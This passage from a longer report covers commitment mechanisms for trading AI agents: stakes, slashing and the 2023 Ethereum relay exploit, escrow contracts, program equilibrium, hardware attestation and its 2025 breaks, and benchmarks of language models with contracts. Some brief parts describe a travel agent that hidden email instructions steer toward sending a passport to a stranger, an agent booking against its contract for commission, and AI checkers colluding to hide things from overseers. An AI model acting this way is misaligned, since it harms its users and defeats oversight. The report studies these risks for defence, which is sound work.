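Delivering is at least as good when

s(p − e) ≥ 1

If B withholds, A's payoffs from delivering and from withholding are both lower by 2, so the condition is the same. With a stake above this minimum, A therefore does best to deliver, whatever B does. If B also posts such a stake, both deliver.

The condition uses p − e rather than p because an honest agent can lose its stake too. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.05, the stake must be at least 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33. An honest A then loses 0.05 × 1.33 ≈ 0.07 on average, which is small compared with the 1 it gains from the trade. The table shows what happens as breaches become harder to establish while e stays at 0.05.

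| Chance of establishing a breach (p) | Smallest stake that works | Average loss to an honest agent | Payoff when both deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.11 | 1.89 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | None | – | – |

At p = 0.1, A must lock up 20 units to trade one, and the risk of a wrong verdict cancels the whole gain from trading. The honest agent's average loss at the smallest workable stake is e / (p − e), which is less than the gain of 1 only if p is more than twice e. So in this game a stake is worth posting only if a cheat is more than twice as likely to lose it as an honest agent. When p equals e, the verdict doesn't depend on what A did, and no stake works, however large.

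A also loses what the locked money could have earned elsewhere. If A could earn 10% a year, locking 1.33 units for a week costs about 0.003, but locking 4 units for a year costs 0.4. A bears this cost whether it delivers or withholds, so the condition for delivering stays the same, but the cost reduces A's gain from trading. With p = 0.3 and a year's wait for the verdict, an honest A would end with 2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.4, which leaves 0.4 of its original gain of 1.

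Each open trade needs its own stake. If a single stake of 1.33 covered ten trades, A would gain 10 by breaking all ten promises and could lose at most 1.33. An agent with a thousand open trades would therefore need about 1,333 units locked.

If a forfeited stake goes to B, it makes up for some of what B lost, but it also gives B a reason to complain about an honest partner. If the judge upholds 5% of false complaints, each one earns B 0.07 on average at no cost, so B would profit by complaining after every trade. The marketplace can prevent this by asking B for a small deposit, d, which B loses if the judge rejects the complaint. A false complaint is then worth 0.07 − 0.95d, which is negative once d is above roughly 0.07. A true complaint is worth 1.07 − 0.2d, so a deposit of 0.1 hardly discourages it.

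### Where stakes fail

The 1 on the right of the condition is what A gains by breaking its promise. More generally, the stake must satisfy s(p − e) ≥ g, where g is that gain, and g can grow after A has locked its money. If another buyer offers A 3 for its unit, A needs a stake of 4 rather than 1.33 to keep delivering to B. Nobody can be sure on Monday what someone will offer on Tuesday, and for any fixed stake, a large enough offer makes breaking the promise profitable. A stake that goes to B and covers the 2 units B expected leaves B no worse off if A sells elsewhere, though it doesn't prevent the breach.

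A stake on the promise to delete records would deter nobody if no one could establish a breach, and it would sometimes take money from honest agents. The client could ask for a promise that is easier to check, such as a promise that an auditor will find no copy on a named server. A stake can bind the agent to that promise, although the agent may still hold a copy somewhere else.

Using more judges reduces errors if the judges make mistakes independently. Suppose three judges each punish a cheat with probability p = 0.8 and an honest agent with probability e = 0.05, and the majority decides. The majority punishes a cheat about 90% of the time and an honest agent about 0.7% of the time, so the smallest stake falls to 1.13 and the honest agent's average loss to less than 0.01. Three copies of one language model reading the same forged delivery record would probably all make the same mistake,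 and the improvement would disappear.

A judge can also take bribes. Schelling saw the same weakness in his house buyer's bet, since the seller could pay the third party to cancel it. If A expects to buy a favourable verdict for b, withholding is worth 3 − b against 2 for delivering, so the stake doesn't deter A if the bribe is below 1. A corrupt judge can also extort honest agents. An A that has delivered would pay almost 1.33 to avoid losing its stake on a false verdict, which is more than it gained from the trade, and a larger stake lets the judge demand more. The marketplace could require a stake from the judge too, but someone else would have to decide when the judge loses it.

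### Slashing, and the proposer who broke his word

Some breaches need no judge because the signed messages are proof enough, as when an agent signs the same hour over to two buyers. Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether, punishes breaches of this kind. Computers called validators take turns proposing blocks, which are batches of transactions, in slots of 12 seconds. In 2023, each validator had to stake 32 ether. A validator may sign only one block header, a short summary of a block, for each slot in which it proposes. If anyone submits two different headers that the same validator signed for the same slot, the protocol slashes the validator, which means it takes part of the stake and expels the validator. For this offence p is close to 1, and e is close to zero unless an operator carelessly runs one key on two machines.

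Both probabilities were therefore about as good as they could be in April 2023, when a proposer broke a signed commitment and made over $20 million. Flashbots' *Post mortem* reconstructs how it did so. Flashbots maintains MEV-Boost, software that lets proposers sell their slots to specialists called builders, who assemble more valuable blocks. A proposer who saw a builder's block could copy the profitable trades in it, so the proposer first commits to the block by signing its header, and a go-between called a relay reveals the transactions only afterwards.

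The attacker registered a validator on 16 March 2023. When the validator's turn to propose a block came, the attacker placed orders designed to attract sandwich bots, programs that profit by trading just before and just after someone else. A builder put the bots' trades in a block and sent it to a relay. The attacker signed an invalid header for that block. The relay checked the signature but not whether the header was valid. The network rejected the block, but the relay still revealed its contents to the attacker. The attacker then proposed a different block in the same slot, which split up the bots' trades and took the bots' money.

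Flashbots put the loss at about $20 million, and prosecutors later put it at about $25 million. The validator's whole stake of 32 ether was worth about $58,000 at the time, and the immediate penalty for signing two headers in one slot was 1 ether, or about $1,800. Even if the validator had lost its whole stake, the gain would have been about 350 times the loss. With p = 1 and e = 0, the condition requires a stake at least as large as the gain, or about 11,000 ether here. If Ethereum had required that stake from every validator, and money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, each would have given up $1 million a year to guard against an opportunity that few proposers ever get.

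Besides risking the stake, a proposer who cheated in the usual way would have had to race the relay, which has a head start in publishing the promised block. Because the header was invalid, the relay had no valid block to publish, so there was no race. The fix left the penalty unchanged, but relays stopped revealing a block's contents unless they had first published it successfully.

While fixing this, the engineers found that a proposer could also see a block's contents by requesting it too late in its slot to propose it. Relays began refusing requests made more than 2 seconds into the slot. Honest validators then started missing their slots, so the relays moved the limit to 3 seconds. Flashbots explains that a relay cannot distinguish an honest proposer delayed, perhaps by distance, from a dishonest one. A stricter limit catches more cheats but also punishes more honest validators, so p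 and e rise together.

Deposits work better elsewhere in the same market. The *optimistic relay documentation* describes a scheme in which builders post collateral with a relay. If a proposer goes unpaid because of a builder's bad bid, the relay operator expects the builder to compensate the proposer within 24 hours and send proof. Otherwise, the operator may pay the proposer from the builder's collateral. The proposer loses roughly the amount of the bid, so the operator knows in advance how much collateral it needs. However, the operator both holds the collateral and judges whether the builder owes compensation.

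### Where the prosecution ended

US prosecutors charged two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering over the April 2023 incident, according to court papers quoted in Lee's *In Trial for Taking $25M from Ethereum Sandwich Bots Defense Expert Supplement* (2025). After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict*, 2025).

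The dispute was partly about what a validator promises by taking part. DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance that supported the defence, told the court that the government was relying on an implied promise to behave as a "legitimate" validator. It argued that anyone can become a validator by staking ether, without agreeing to any terms, and that the protocol guides validators only through profits and penalties. On this view, a validator who breaks the rules and accepts the penalty has not lied to anyone.

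On 16 November 2026, Judge Clarke acquitted both brothers on every count. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports the judge's reasons. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person who receives it. The relay never looked at the false entries in the header, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". Clarke allowed that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, but described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The money laundering count depended on the fraud count, so it failed too. The case is closed and will not be retried.

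In the opinion quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, the judge did not decide whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. Still, three and a half years after the incident, the criminal case had added nothing to the protocol's own penalty. Two agents that rely on a stake alone should choose its size as if no court will add a further penalty.

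### Language models with enforceable contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how enforceable payments affect the choices of language models. Six models played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. One was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the exchange game. The others were a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which an investor depends on a partner to share the returns, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5 and both receive the lower price. Whoever named the higher price then pays the other $2.

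The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and tested every combination of models three times under each of several arrangements:

- With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
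- With reputation, players changed partners each round and could see a new partner's record. In one version they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments to each other that depended on their actions.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on which one to use.

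A contract can solve the exchange game by itself. Suppose A and B agree that if one delivers and the other withholds, the one who withheld pays the other 1.5. If B delivers, A gets 2 for delivering and 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 for withholding. If B withholds, A gets 1.5 for delivering and 1 for withholding. Delivering is better by 0.5 either way, so both deliver and neither has to pay.

Tewolde and colleagues scaled the payoffs in every game so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. They could not run that simulation for reputation.

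| Arrangement | Average score | Score after the population adapts |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Contracts did best on average. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, which suggests that contracts worked because the payments changed those payoffs and gave selfish models a reason to cooperate.

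Scores varied widely between models. With contracts, the non-reasoning Gemini model scored 1.138, while Claude scored 0.557 and GPT-4o 0.450. A model can score above 1, the payoff from full cooperation, because a contract can move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these deals. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to coordinate in a stag hunt, possibly because contracts were too complicated for weaker models.

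The test software applied every contract exactly as the players had agreed. Models could not refuse to pay, hide what they had done or bribe a judge, and they did not have to lock up money beforehand. In the stake formula, p was 1, e was 0 and capital was free. The score of 0.801 is therefore evidence about how well models write and respond to enforceable contracts, and it should be lower in a marketplace that has to enforce the contracts itself.

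Even in theory, perfect enforcement did not make cooperation certain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game, given enough expected future rounds where the games repeat. (For reputation, the proof covers the version with the longer records.) But everyone defecting remains an equilibrium. If B is going to reject any contract and withhold, A gains nothing by accepting one, and with no contract in force A's best reply is to withhold. A cannot always fix this alone. An earlier result by Jackson and Wilkie, which Tewolde and colleagues cite, shows that payments each player commits to unilaterally do not bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so someone has to get both agents to sign a contract.

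### What a contract cannot tell apart

Agents that have signed a contract may still lose something, because the contract can depend only on what its terms can distinguish. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents build software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can observe effort, both agents may still do the minimum.

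One change to the exchange game shows the problem. Suppose one time in ten A's unit has spoiled, and A can see this but neither B nor the judge can. A sound unit is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, as before, so delivering it adds 1 to their combined payoff. A spoiled unit is worth 0.5 to A and nothing to B, so delivering it subtracts 0.5. Their combined payoff is highest if A delivers sound units and keeps spoiled ones, which adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 on average.

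No stake can make A follow that plan if A cares only about its own payoff. Let f = s(p − e) be the extra amount A expects to lose by withholding. A delivers a sound unit only if f is at least 1, and a spoiled one if f is at least 0.5. Any stake large enough to make A deliver sound units therefore also makes it deliver spoiled ones, and the combined gain is 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. With no stake, A delivers nothing and the gain is zero. The gain of 0.85 is only 0.05 less than the plan would give, but a larger stake or a more honest judge would not recover the difference.

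Huang and colleagues state the general version in terms of possible situations, which a contract's language sorts into groups. The contract must apply one rule to a whole group, even if the best actions differ within it. Write W*(ω) for the highest total payoff available in situation ω, and W(M, ω) for the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under a rule M. The average loss is

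Δ(M) = E[ W*(ω) − W(M, ω) ]

Their theorem is that Δ(M) is above zero for every rule the language allows, and a corollary is that no choice of rule can make the loss arbitrarily small.

The theorem rests on the strong assumption that, under any rule, there is a positive chance of situations in which none of the best combinations of actions is an equilibrium. The result then follows almost immediately, because the agents must fall short in those situations. The main disagreement is therefore about how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues say that it fails when a contract can distinguish everything relevant, or when payments can be unlimited and depend on the right outcome, and they argue that fully specified contracts are unrealistic. In the spoiled-unit example, a cheap test for spoilage would remove the loss. Letting B see the unit first would also remove it, because B would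 gladly accept a small payment to release A from delivering something worthless.

Their own remedy is an agent that maximises its own payoff plus λ times everyone's combined payoff, where λ measures how much it cares about others. Without a stake, this agent always keeps a spoiled unit, and it delivers a sound one if λ is above 1, because delivery lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the combined payoff by 1. A stake lets a less generous agent do the same. Suppose λ is 0.5, a forfeited stake goes to B, and A expects to forfeit 0.6 more by withholding than by delivering. Delivering a sound unit is then worth −1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 to A, and delivering a spoiled one is worth −0.5 − 0.25 + 0.6 = −0.15. A therefore keeps a spoiled unit and delivers a sound one, which neither its generosity nor the stake alone would have been enough to make it do.

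Huang and colleagues also ran experiments in which language models shared a limited resource. Groups of prosocial models earned more together, overused the resource less and made it last longer than selfish groups did, under every type of contract tested. Models did better with contracts they wrote themselves than with no contract, but much worse than with the best possible contracts. But selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, so Huang and colleagues call for ways to certify to an agent's partners that it is cooperative. B would need such a certificate before accepting a smaller stake from an A that says it cares.

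## Promises carried out by code

An agent that has posted a stake can still withhold its unit if someone offers enough for it. It can give up that option by handing the unit to a program that will deliver it under fixed conditions, as long as the agent keeps no means of stopping the program.

### An escrow for the exchange game

Suppose both units are tokens recorded on a blockchain. A smart contract is a program that runs on the blockchain and can hold such tokens. The whole network runs its code and checks the result, so neither A nor B can make it do anything the code does not allow. The trade then goes as follows:

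1. A and B agree on a contract with two rules. Once it holds both units, it sends each one to the other agent. If it holds only one unit at noon on Tuesday, it returns that unit to its owner.
2. One of them publishes the contract, and both check that the published code is the code they agreed on.
3. A transfers its unit to the contract and cannot get it back before noon on Tuesday.
4. B transfers its unit, and the contract swaps the two at once.

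The agents now choose whether to deposit, and the payoffs are:

| | B deposits | B does not deposit |
|---|---|---|
| **A deposits** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A does not deposit** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A cannot lose by depositing, and it gains 1 if B deposits too. The contract removes the payoff of 0, which made delivering risky, and the payoff of 3, which made withholding attractive. Schelling said that players who move simultaneously both need enforceable promises. The contract provides them, because A's unit goes to B only if B's unit goes to A.

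It is still an equilibrium for neither agent to deposit, since A gains nothing by depositing alone. But depositing can be worthwhile even if A has very little confidence that B will deposit. If depositing costs a fee of 0.01, A does better to deposit whenever it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that B will too.

The escrow also protects B better than a stake does when A gets a tempting late offer. If another buyer offers A 10 for its unit on Monday night, after A has deposited it, A cannot accept until the deadline has passed. If the offer comes before the deposit, A doesn't deposit, and B loses the trade but keeps its own unit.

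### Goods the program cannot hold

Many promises concern things that no blockchain records, but a contract can still check the delivery if the goods are a digital file. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) describes a contract in which both sides put down a deposit. Suppose a file is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 6 and each deposit is 3. The seller publishes the contract, which contains the price and the file's hash, and deposits 3. The buyer deposits 3 and pays the 6 into the contract. The seller then sends the encrypted file directly to the buyer, who decrypts it, hashes it and compares the result with the published hash.

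If the buyer accepts the file, the contract returns both deposits and pays the seller. If the buyer complains, it must submit what it received, and the contract repeats the check. If the hashes differ, the buyer gets its 9 back and the seller loses its deposit. If they match, the seller gets the price and the buyer loses its deposit for a false complaint. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari use backward induction to show that self-interested players will both be honest.

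The hash has a larger role here than in a sealed promise, because the contract pays out according to whether the hash matches. A matching hash does not show that the file is any good, so the buyer must know beforehand that the hash belongs to the file it wants. If the buyer never answers, the deposits and the payment stay locked permanently, because the contract has no rule for that case.

A contract for physical goods has to rely on the buyer's word that they arrived. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a contract in which buyer and seller each deposit twice the price, so each deposits 12 for goods priced at 6. When the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived, the buyer withdraws 6 and the seller withdraws 18. A buyer who receives the goods but stays silent forfeits that 6, which is a reason to confirm, but the silence also costs the seller 18. *An Incentive-Compatible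 Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) expresses doubt that any contract can guarantee, as one can for files, that the buyer gets physical goods if and only if the seller gets the money.

Shopping agents can already use escrow. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), Coinbase and Shopify launched a contract in 2025 that holds a buyer's payment for a limited time and lets the buyer reclaim it when the time runs out. That contract controls the money but not the hotel room or stock the business has set aside. If the business's hold on a room ends first, the buyer's money stays locked for a room that someone else may have taken. If the escrow ends first, the business is still holding the room for a buyer who can take the money back.

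### Programs that read each other

The swap works because the contract controls both units. Game theorists have studied a different arrangement, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. The idea goes back to the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz gave it its standard form in 2004 as program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

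Tennenholtz's best-known program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In the exchange game, cooperating means delivering and defecting means withholding. The table gives the payoffs if A and B can each submit CliqueBot, a program that always delivers, or a program that always withholds.

| | B: CliqueBot | B: always deliver | B: always withhold |
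|---|---|---|---|
| **A: CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A: always deliver** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A: always withhold** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both submit CliqueBot, both deliver and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's CliqueBot detects that the code differs and withholds, so B gets at most 1. B therefore does best to submit CliqueBot, and the same reasoning applies to A. In the original game, A could not respond to B's withholding because they chose at the same time. Here A's program responds to B's program, so B loses A's unit if it submits a program that might cheat.

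Two programs that always withhold are also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. Program equilibrium therefore makes cooperation stable but does not guarantee it.

CliqueBot is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which changes nothing about how it runs, makes the two defect against each other. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce identical code.

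Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) constructs programs that can cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with a program that defects against them. A later example, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot can't lose its unit to a program that defects.

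The outcome is harder to see when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy delivers only if it can prove that the other will, which looks circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, solves this problem. If a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "DupocBot delivers to its copy". DupocBot's code makes it deliver if it finds a proof of that statement, so the condition holds and a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Critch and others that the copies find the proof and both cooperate if the limit on its length is large enough.

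A third kind of program runs the other program to see what it does. Two programs that did only this would simulate each other forever. The version in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) avoids this by cooperating without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its action. Every chain of simulations then eventually ends in cooperation, which each program in the chain copies, so two copies of the program always cooperate. Against such a program in the exchange game, always withholding earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2ε on average. This is less than the 2 from cooperating if ε is below one half.

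Real agents rarely have this much access to each other. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption, since outsiders may be able to query a deployed model but not read its weights. They extended the theory to programs that get only partial information, and in their simulated prisoner's dilemmas more information led to more cooperation. They also see a risk in this, because if developers use one AI system to check another, the two may cooperate to hide something from the people relying on the check.

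### Naming, running and controlling a program

All of these results assume that the program a player submits is the program that plays. In practice, someone has to ensure this. Suppose A sends B the code of CliqueBot and its hash. B can read the code and check that it matches the hash, but A could still run different code or none.

Attestation deals with part of this problem. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area closed off from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that B can trace to the manufacturer. If the signed hash matches the hash of the code B has read, B knows that a genuine chip has loaded CliqueBot, whereas an agent's signature identifies only a key.

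A could still let CliqueBot run, see that its output is "deliver", and keep the unit. The output takes effect only if the program, rather than A, controls the unit. The table distinguishes the three things B might have.

| What B has | What B can conclude | What A can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the program | Which program A is referring to | Run a different program |
| An attestation | Which program a certain machine has loaded | Ignore the program's output |
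| The program's sole control of the unit | The unit will move only as the program directs | Nothing with that unit |

People tend to cite claims about an agent's program or machine as though they established who can move the unit. "The agent runs open-source code with this hash" identifies only a program, and "the agent runs in a secure enclave" describes only a machine, so B can't learn from either who has that control.

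A blockchain escrow needs no attestation, because the network that records the escrowed funds also runs the program. An agent that makes bank payments from an ordinary server would need an attestation, and the bank would have to accept instructions only from the attested program.

### How the binding comes undone

Five things have to hold before handing an action to a program binds it.

The program must have exclusive control of the unit. If A created the key that moves the unit and gave the program a copy, A can still move the unit. A may also be able to break the promise by switching the program off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* considers a commitment made by changing a model's weights so that the model takes the promised action, and notes that the user could still shut the agent down.

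The code must control every way of performing the act. A could place a data set in escrow for release only to B, then sell a second copy to someone else. The token in the exchange game doesn't have this problem, because only one record of it exists. The problem is serious for the agent that promised to delete customer records, because a program can delete only the copy it controls, and there may be others.

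For the code to bind A, nobody can hold a key that replaces it. Developers have good reason to keep one for repairing faults, but if A holds it, A can change the rules after B has deposited. Even without such a key, a network's developers and users can override a program's result if enough of them agree. In June 2016 an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) puts the loss at more than four million ether, then worth about $60 million. The contract had run as written, but the network's developers and users adopted new software that reversed the loss. Those who rejected the new software carried on with the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

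Code can carry out a promise correctly only if its inputs are true. A contract that releases payment on delivery needs someone to report the delivery. In one commerce protocol for agents, an evaluator agent does this by judging the goods before the escrow pays out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly operate it, flood the pool of candidates with its own evaluators, or insert one at the moment of assignment. The contract would then pay for worthless goods even though its code worked as written.

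Finally, the other side must be able to assess the code. The DAO's contract was public, but its developers had missed a flaw in it. Landis and Schwartzbach say that only a small minority of smart contracts have been formally proved correct. B can read the two rules of the exchange-game escrow in a minute. But if a language model controls A's unit, B can have the weights, the prompt and a valid attestation for both, and still be unsure what the model will do.

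Ciliberto and colleagues propose a way to use a language model without predicting its behavior. Their system, Proof-Carrying Contracts, lets the model make the decisions but places a program called the Airlock between the model and everything it could affect. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the trusted program can stay small.

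In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and a €300 fee. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel's rating is 5 and no valid proof of compliance exists. Later, hidden instructions in an email lead the agent to try to send the passport to a stranger. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to detect the instructions. Once the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the fee, whether or not the family still wants to pay.

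The design meets several of the five conditions directly. The agent can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools, and both parties check the Airlock's code by attestation before signing. The design still depends on accurate reports from the tools, and the Airlock will enforce even a badly written contract. It also restricts the agent but doesn't make it do the job. An agent that booked nothing would break no clause, and the family would get its €300 back after 30 days but have no trip.

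### Attested hardware after the 2025 attacks

Several of these designs rely on attestation, which became less credible in 2025 when researchers disclosed a series of attacks that let someone with physical access to a machine defeat its protections. The attacks included WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail affects the newest trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD, and with them the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which run most large models.

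*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation that described no real program and passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An agent able to do the same could show B an attestation for CliqueBot that passes verification while running something else.

The chipmakers do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change this position. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD said it had no plans for mitigations, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide from August, says AMD has since begun to narrow the range of physical attacks it excludes. *TEE Anchor* (2026), from September, says a full repair requires changes to the processor itself, so machines already in use will keep the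 weakness.

How much this matters depends on who has the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that a guarded data centre is harder to attack because outsiders cannot reach the hardware. If A rents a server from a large cloud provider, B has to trust the provider not to help A. If A keeps the server in its own office, A has both a motive to cheat and physical access, so B should give the attestation much less weight. A small trade may still be safe, since few people would attack a server to gain one unit.

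B has to trust the manufacturer in either case. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), nothing in the technology would stop a chipmaker from colluding with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a fake machine. The paper also describes an older flaw, now known as ÆPIC Leak, that let attackers forge attestations using software alone.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

A proof can replace some of this trust in hardware. Cryptographers can build a short proof that a particular model, given a particular input, produced a particular output, without revealing the model's weights. Anyone can check the proof, no matter which machine ran the model.

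The computation required has limited its use. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such methods could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model alone. More recent evidence of use is scarce. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that helps agents decide whom to trust, specifies a registry for recording checks of agents' work, including proofs of this kind and attestations. The standard's other registries opened in January 2026 and soon listed more than 170,000 agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working deployment of the registry for checks as of 13 May.

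Even if proofs took less computation, they would not commit an agent to act on its model's output. Suppose A proves that its model, given a description of the exchange game, answered "I will deliver". The proof concerns a computation that has already finished. A can still withhold, because the model's answer doesn't transfer the unit. For its next trade, A can use another model, or the same model with a prompt that tells it to cheat. If the model's answers vary from one run to the next, A can also run it twenty times and prove only the answer it likes.

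To make the proof bind, A would have to hand the unit to a program that moves it only when it receives an output with a valid proof. That program would also need to fix the model, the prompt and the source of randomness before anyone sees an answer. A would then have bound itself to whatever the model decides, because the program would control the unit.

### What language models do with program-enforced contracts

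Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested how models behave with and without such a program. In their benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of the same model move across a board of 16 squares towards a goal. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Both players start with two green chips. One also has 14 red chips and the other has 14 blue, so a player often needs its partner's chips. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points and each chip left over is worth 5. A player who fails to reach the goal scores nothing.

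In the main version, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves instead of swapping chips on the spot. A player who keeps a promise loses a chip worth 5 points, and a player who has already secured its own path may no longer need its partner. Without contracts, the models failed to make 32% of promised payments on average, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they had run out of chips.

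In the version with program-enforced contracts, the players first negotiated which squares each would give a chip for. A language model wrote the terms in a structured form, and both players had to accept them. The game's software then transferred the chip whenever a player reached a listed square. A player who had no chip to give scored 0 for the whole game. The table shows the joint score, where 1 means that both players reached their goals by a shortest route.

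| Model | Promised payments not honoured, no contract | Joint score, no contract | Joint score, program-enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The gain came from the three models that had scored worst. Haiku and Maverick had little to gain because they had mostly kept their promises and reached their goals without the contract. Scout broke half its promises, but the contract did not help it, so something besides unreliable promises was also holding the models back.

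The contracts bound only the promises they covered. Players with a contract still made side promises about other squares and broke 29% of them, almost as many as before. The enforcement was part stake and part escrow. The software did not take the chips when the players signed, as the exchange-game escrow would have, so a player could use them elsewhere and be unable to hand them over. The score of 0 was meant to deter this.

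On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with program-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract, and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. For the ordinary-language contracts, a judge model read the whole negotiation before each move and decided whether the contract covered it. Its errors don't explain the low finishing rate, since it made only 3 in 1,155 approved moves. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few for both players to finish. Players with program-enforced contracts made up the shortfall with further promises, while those with ordinary-language contracts made less than half as many and cited their contract 94% of the time when they refused a deal. They seem to have treated a loosely worded agreement as if it settled everything.

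On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, program-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A self-interested agent in the stronger position would therefore have little reason to sign one unless the other side offered it something in return.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models that are no longer among the strongest and paired each only with itself, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer models or mixed pairs. An earlier experiment found a similar effect of complexity. In *Get It Cooperating* (2024), Yan, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4 agents contracts with automatic payments, and in a prisoner's dilemma the agents agreed to cooperate after about one round. In a longer game of harvesting apples, a simple contract raised the average reward by a third, but letting the agents choose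 whom to contract with and for how long made them play worse.

### The case for software commitments

Sun and colleagues argue that laws and regulation are too slow for games that mix people and algorithms, especially when the players have never met. Much research on cooperative AI assumes that agents can commit, or that a trustworthy central mediator will do it for them. Sun and colleagues think blockchains are the best place to study what happens when real money depends on that assumption, because people have attacked commitments there for years.

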